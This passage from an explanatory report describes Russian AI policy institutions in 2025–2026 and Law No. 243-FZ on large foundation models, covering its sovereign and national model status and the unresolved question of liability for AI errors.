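The Analytical Center lost most of its AI work to HSE University in 2022. It seems to have regained a leading role in June 2025, when the government created the AI Development Center. A law on large AI models followed in July 2026. The law covers some questions that the Code had left to companies, but not who is responsible for a model's mistakes.

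### The AI Development Center

In June 2025 Interfax reported that the government was setting up the new center at the Analytical Center. *Объединения и институты развития, формирующие правила игры* (2026), an article in a partner supplement of the business newspaper Vedomosti, also places it there and describes its job as strategic support for key projects. *The Center for Artificial Intelligence Development under the Government of Russia*, a www1.ru news report on the first session, does not mention the Analytical Center. The accounts are compatible, but the center's placement there still lacks confirmation from a government page.

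Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who also heads the Government Office, oversees the center, and Ildar Akhmetov runs it. At its first session, in August 2025, representatives of business and the regions discussed how to introduce AI in public administration and the economy more cheaply, mainly by finding systems that work in one place and copying them elsewhere. The center already had about ten systems ready for use at the federal level, including services for analyzing geospatial data, processing documents and handling citizens' appeals.

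A region that wanted software to sort complaints, for example, could pick a ready-made system from a catalog on a federal platform instead of commissioning its own. The center planned to base the platform on the Moscow Region's "Digital Region" portal. It would collect feedback through Gosuslugi, the state's website for public services, and propose ways to remove obstacles. Participants in the session had already named one obstacle, a shortage of data-processing capacity.

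The new center does different work from the Center of Expertise, the Analytical Center's earlier AI office, and none of its known tasks concerns ethics or the Code. It would be a mistake to treat it as the old office renamed, even if both belonged to the same organization.

The Analytical Center also continued to work with research centers. In 2025 its experts selected seven winners of a state grant competition, according to spbtech.ru's *Research Center "Strong Artificial Intelligence in Industry"*. One winner was a center at ITMO University in St. Petersburg that had also won in 2021.

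### The National Center and the portal

It is unclear what became of the National Center for AI Development, the unit at HSE University that took over the forum and the portal in 2022. The government created it to serve the federal AI project, which was originally due to end in December 2024. However, spbtech.ru describes the 2025 grant competition as part of a federal project with the same name, so the original end date does not show whether the center closed.

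The Ministry of Economic Development now appears to do some of the National Center's work. The ministry's slides from 2026 describe a project office called SAPFIR that coordinates the country's AI research agenda and 13 research centers. Six of the centers have programs running from 2023 to 2026, and seven have programs for 2025 and 2026. Supporting such centers had been one of the National Center's tasks. But the slides do not mention the National Center, so they are not evidence that the ministry closed it or absorbed its staff.

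The current operator of ai.gov.ru is also unconfirmed. A copy of the portal at an HSE University address fits with the university being its registered owner in 2023, but the news on that copy dates from around autumn 2024. The new center's planned platform for sharing AI systems is a separate project with a different purpose, so it does not imply that the Analytical Center has taken the portal back.

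### The Alliance since 2025

The Code reportedly had more than 900 signatories by 2025, compared with 820 in September 2024. If both figures are right, recruitment slowed considerably after that month's congress. A draft education annex to the Code dates from November 2025. Such an annex could be more useful to a school or university than the general principles, since the Code contains little that is specific to teaching.

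The Commission continued to operate. Vedomosti credits it with maintaining a layer of "soft law" that reacts to new developments faster than legislation. The article introduces people whom the supplement chose for their work on AI rules, so its praise of their organizations deserves some caution. Under the Commission's rules, the members elected in July 2024 were due for re-election in July 2026.

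The Alliance was also developing MERA, a family of benchmarks (sets of standard tasks) that, according to Vedomosti, it offers the industry as a common way to compare AI models. A shared test could help buyers choose between competing Russian models. However, the Alliance's members build some of the leading ones, so the association that represents the developers also influences how buyers judge their products. The Code raises a similar problem.

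In July 2026, Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank said in a conference statement by AI Alliance (2026) that the Alliance's members together "form the main foundation of Russia's sovereign AI". His examples were Yandex's Alice AI models and those of T-Technologies, the group that includes T-Bank. "Sovereign" would soon have a legal definition, which some of the models he had in mind might not meet.

### Law No. 243-FZ

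The Ministry of Digital Development wrote the first draft of the law, and the government sent a heavily revised version to parliament. The State Duma, the lower house, passed it in all three readings within two days, according to CNews's *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026). The final vote was on 8 July 2026. Vladimir Putin signed the law later that month, and it appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

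Earlier versions of the law would have regulated the whole AI market. Lawmakers narrowed it to large foundation models, according to the law firm Pepeliaev Group's summary, *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). A foundation model is a general system that developers can build other software on. To fall under the law, it must be suitable for many different tasks and have at least one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. T-Technologies' T-Pro 2.1, with 32 billion parameters, is large enough to qualify, but the company's speech recognition model T-one, with 70 million, is not.

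The law creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national" models. For both, the developer must be a company under Russian control, the data must stay in Russian-owned data centers in Russia, and the model must pass a check against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The developer of a sovereign model must also carry out every stage of the work itself and be able to reproduce the whole process. A national model may contain foreign components if they have an open license.

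Roman Kuznetsov of the Ministry of Digital Development gave Sber's GigaChat as an example of a sovereign model and YandexGPT as an example of a national one, according to Dmitry Goncharuk's *Совет Федерации одобрил базовый закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026) in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Vedyakhin used "sovereign" more loosely in a statement published three days after the upper house approved the law, counting Yandex's models as sovereign. These examples are only illustrations, because the government still has to decide how a model obtains either status.

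State support is available only for sovereign and national models, and the government can reserve whole fields of use for them. In an interview with the broadcaster Vesti (2026), Grigorenko mentioned education, public administration and digital security as fields that matter to the state. From March 2027, developers of these models may also train them on copyrighted works without the owners' consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is publicly available without technical restrictions.

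The companies most likely to benefit are leading members of the Alliance. The law firm Firm.One, in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), warned that such advantages could draw the competition authority's attention to the developers. Few firms can afford the computing power and data for a large model, and a reserved market would make it even harder for others to compete. If the authority judged a developer dominant, it could act against discriminatory terms or unfair refusals to share data.

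According to Firm.One, the law's support measures for developers of sovereign and national models also include the chance to help draft ethical rules for AI. This is the law's closest known connection with the Code. Putin had asked companies to write such rules, and the law now gives some of them a legal basis to do so. It is uncertain whether "ethical rules" includes the existing Code.

Summaries of the law by three law firms, Pepeliaev Group, Firm.One and sl.legal (*Russia adopted its first AI law*, 2026), do not mention the Code, the Alliance or the Analytical Center. The summaries are short compliance guides for companies, so they may omit references that the law contains.

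### What the government still has to decide

Vedomosti counted more than ten places where the law refers to later acts by the government or other authorized bodies. These acts must specify which fields to reserve for Russian models, how to check a model against moral values, and how developers get access to state data. Vyacheslav Volodin, the Duma's speaker, called the law a framework and said deputies would have to return to its main provisions before the end of 2026, according to the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026).

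In October the Ministry of Digital Development was still preparing six government resolutions, according to Bogdan Bobrov's *Закон для нейросети* (2026) in Rossiyskaya Gazeta. That month, Tatyana Matveeva of the presidential administration said officials were still drafting the acts on cultural and spiritual values, as Tatyana Samusenko reported in *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

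Bobrov writes that the law's "main provisions" took effect on 1 September 2026, but sl.legal describes these as general organizational provisions. The rules on labeling and copyright, and the duties of developers of sovereign and national models, start on 1 March 2027. A company already using another model in a reserved field on that date can keep using it until 1 September 2032 if it processes and stores the data in Russia.

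### An X-ray program under the law and the Code

The Code covers only matters that Russian law and technical regulation do not, so each new law can reduce its scope. The AI law does not apply to the Moscow company that sells software for reading X-rays if its program can only read X-rays. However many parameters the program has, it is not a foundation model, because a foundation model must be suitable for many different tasks. In that case, the Code still covers the same matters for the company as it did in 2021.

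The position changes if the company adapts a large general model to examine scans and write reports for doctors, because modifying a model can be enough to make a company its developer under the law. If the adapted model has national status, the law will require the company from March 2027 to take security measures, set rules and limits for the model's use, and keep enough technical documentation for others to assess its safety. The voluntary Code had only encouraged this kind of care.

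If the model misses a tumor and the doctor relies on its report, the patient could blame the company, the hospital or the developer of the original model. An earlier version of the bill divided liability among the participants in detail, but lawmakers removed this part. The law makes companies liable for violating its provisions, but that does not determine who pays for a wrong diagnosis. The authorities have not yet set specific penalties for violations.

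The patient would therefore have to rely on general Russian law. Where that law gives no answer, the Code's principle that humans are always responsible for what AI systems do still applies. This prevents the company from blaming the AI system, but it does not help the patient decide whether the company, the hospital or the original developer is responsible.

A further law could also govern responsibility for AI errors, instead of leaving it to the Code. Bobrov reports that an expert draft "on the safe use of artificial intelligence systems" would divide this responsibility and add requirements for producers and operators. The draft was still a proposal in October 2026.

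The law makes less difference to openness about the use of AI. Labeling audio and visual material made with a large model remains voluntary for users, though sites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must give them the means to do it. The Code recommends telling people when they are dealing with a machine if their rights are at stake. This covers a different situation, so the recommendation still has a purpose.

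### Who makes AI policy in 2026

More state bodies are now responsible for AI than in 2020, when the Ministry of Economic Development ran the federal project. In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI, according to business-magazine.online's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026). The descriptions below draw mainly on Vedomosti, www1.ru, sl.legal and the economic ministry's slides.

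| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Digital Development | Prepares the acts under the new law; would become the main AI regulator under a draft resolution |
| Ministry of Economic Development | Coordinates AI research through SAPFIR |
| Government Office | Spreads good practice to other ministries and regions |
| Presidential commission | Uses its authority to speed up the adoption of AI |
| AI Development Center | Supports key projects and selects systems for wider use |

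These bodies sometimes want different things. The economic ministry complains in its slides that a 70-day approval process for foreigners who want to join Russian AI research and proposals for compulsory certification of every AI model are holding research back.

Companies also have a say, but the best-documented venue for this is ANO Digital Economy. In August 2026 it hosted talks between the regulator and leading technology companies on the acts under the new law, according to Dmitry Bevza's *На площадке АНО "Цифровая экономика" обсудили подзаконные акты по ИИ* (2026). Members of the Alliance may well have attended, though Bevza's report does not describe the Alliance as an organizer.

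Cooperation between the Alliance and the AI Development Center is so far undocumented. Vedomosti describes them as parts of the same network of rule-makers but mentions no shared agreement, working group or event. The www1.ru report says that companies took part in the center's first session but does not name them, so Alliance members may have attended. They would have an obvious subject to discuss with the center, since the Alliance keeps a library of verified AI use cases and the center is building a catalog of systems for officials to reuse.
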